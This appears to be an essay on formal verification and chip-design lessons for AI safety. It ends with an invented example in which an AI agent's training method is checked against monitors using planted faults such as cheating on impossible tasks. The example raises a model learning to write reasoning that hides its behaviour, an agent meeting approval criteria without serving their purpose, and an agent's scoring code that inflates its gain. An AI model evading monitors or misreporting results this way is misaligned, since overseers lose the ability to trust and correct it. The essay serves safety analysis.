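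In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, and software extracted its method as a Python program. Researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. In chip terms, they had recovered something like RTL from a trained network. Tegmark would outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them. But addition is among the easiest things to specify, which is also why formal proof first succeeded on arithmetic circuits.

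In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain internal faults in the program, but it didn't show that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. If every failure had a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

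Dickson also thinks the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate several years of its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting conditions, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will make such models much better before it is too late.

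Defenders reply that this attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one they are making. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. They also don't want to prove things about arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Anyone can recheck a proof, so a customer would no longer need to trust the designer's competence or honesty.

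Both sides of this argument have drawn on chip practice. A sceptic with hardware experience noted that engineers prove small parts of a chip and rely on random simulation for the whole, even though digital logic is already simplified to 0s and 1s. One proof about a circuit that divides high-precision numbers took seven and a half hours of computing. Defenders answered that a computer needs to find a proof only once, can work on many proofs in parallel, and can use each result as an assumption in a larger proof. Intel's experience supports both sides. It reused its arithmetic proofs for years, but its proofs for one part of the Core i7 missed a faulty protocol between that part and a neighbouring one.

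Another objection is that a program proven to do what its owner wants might still cause harm elsewhere. Its ordinary requests might set off an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database, for example. Ruling this out would require a description of every system the program might affect. Even a description of one situation can be unrealistic. While working on Amazon's drones, Cook found that the guarantees of formally verified collision-avoidance software assumed objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude.

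The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because companies that built only verified tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. Some defenders of formal verification expected AI to prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician by 2026, and thought this would open up many uses in safety. Making proofs easier to produce makes verified software more practical, but it doesn't supply the models and measurements that Dickson says are missing. The chip evidence suggests that proof has the best prospects in the equipment around an AI model, such as the program that controls access to its weights, where people can say exactly what should never happen.

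### Five lessons tried on a new training method

The five lessons below and their applications to AI are inferences from the record of chip design automation. They are easiest to judge using a single example, in which all the figures are invented.

Suppose a company trains its model by rewarding correct final answers. An AI agent proposes that a second model also grade each step of the written reasoning. On small models, this change raises the score on 1,000 programming tasks from 60 to 66 percent. The agent's 3,000 lines of code pass their tests, and the agent recommends the method for the next large training run.

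Intel and IBM usually had programs that checked a kind of work before they had programs that did it. An AI company could likewise test its safety checks before letting agents propose training methods. For example, staff could train 20 small models to have a hidden fault, such as cheating when a task is impossible, once with the old training method and once with an agent's method. The company's monitors might detect 18 of the faults with the old method but only 11 with the agent's. The test would need 40 small training runs and a few weeks. The company would also learn less than IBM did, because IBM's checker determined exactly whether two circuits were equivalent. Planted faults may be easier to detect than unintended ones, and this is the main reason to doubt that the lesson transfers.

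Chip designers also restricted what they built so that they could check it, for example by using a common clock and connecting storage cells into chains. The company could similarly forbid any training method that rewards the reasoning its monitors read. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high grade but hides what it is doing. The agent therefore revises its method to grade intermediate versions of the program instead of the reasoning. This lowers the score by three percentage points to 63 percent, and the monitors detect 17 of the 20 faults. A competitor may not accept the lower score, and IBM relaxed its own rules when rivals pushed processors towards higher speeds. The restriction also helps less than it did in chip design, because readable reasoning is only partial evidence of what a model is doing, whereas IBM's rules let programs generate tests for the logic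 directly.

The company keeps the checker independent, as chip teams do by having different engineers write the RTL and the tests. Its evaluation team writes new tests from the proposal without seeing the agent's code. Another company's model reviews all 3,000 lines, and a researcher reads the 200 that calculate rewards and scores. The researcher notices that the scoring program ignores tasks on which the model runs out of time. The revised method solved 620 of 1,000 tasks and ran out of time on 16, so the program divided 620 by 984 and reported 63 percent instead of 62. The old method never ran out of time, so the gain is two points instead of three. A similar correction reduces the first version's gain from six points to five.

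This independence takes extra work, produces false alarms and may reveal confidential research to a competitor. It is also incomplete, because different companies' models can still make the same mistakes. People are a more independent check, but there are too few of them to read everything.

The Pentium 4 team agreed on its tapeout criteria more than a year in advance. In this case, the company wrote its criteria before the agent ran any experiments. They require a gain of at least two points on unseen tests and at least 17 detected faults, and they forbid rewarding the agent for the reasoning that the monitors read. Without them, managers who had just seen a six-point gain might have decided that detecting 11 faults was enough. Fixed criteria can block a good idea for a bad reason, so somebody needs the authority to change them and must record why. However, Intel knew what its processor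 was for, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody thought to put in the criteria. An agent that knows the criteria can also aim to meet them without achieving their purpose.

Finally, chipmakers can repair some faults after release because designers left room for updates. The AI company keeps its previous model ready to take over and records every dataset, research result and later model that depends on the new method, though it has to pay for the spare capacity and record-keeping. If a fault appears after two months, the company can at least use the records to find what to recheck. But a faulty processor doesn't help design the next one unless engineers use it to, whereas a faulty AI model may already have written its successor's training data. The strongest reason for caution, given by Bowkis and colleagues, is that a repair may come too late.

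The approval record for the two versions looks like this:

| Requirement | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 2 points on unseen tests | 5 points | 2 points |
| Monitors detect at least 17 of 20 planted faults | 11 | 17 |
| No reward for reasoning that the monitors read | Fails | Passes |
| A researcher has read the code for rewards and scores | Yes | Yes |
| Previous model ready, and dependent work recorded | Yes | Yes |
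| Decision | Rejected | Approved for one medium-sized run |

The heads of research and safety both sign the approval, which lapses if anyone changes the reward or wants to train a larger model, because the monitors' results come from small models. The medium-sized run will show whether the two-point gain holds. It will be weaker evidence of whether the monitors still work, since nobody will know how many faults they should find in the new model.
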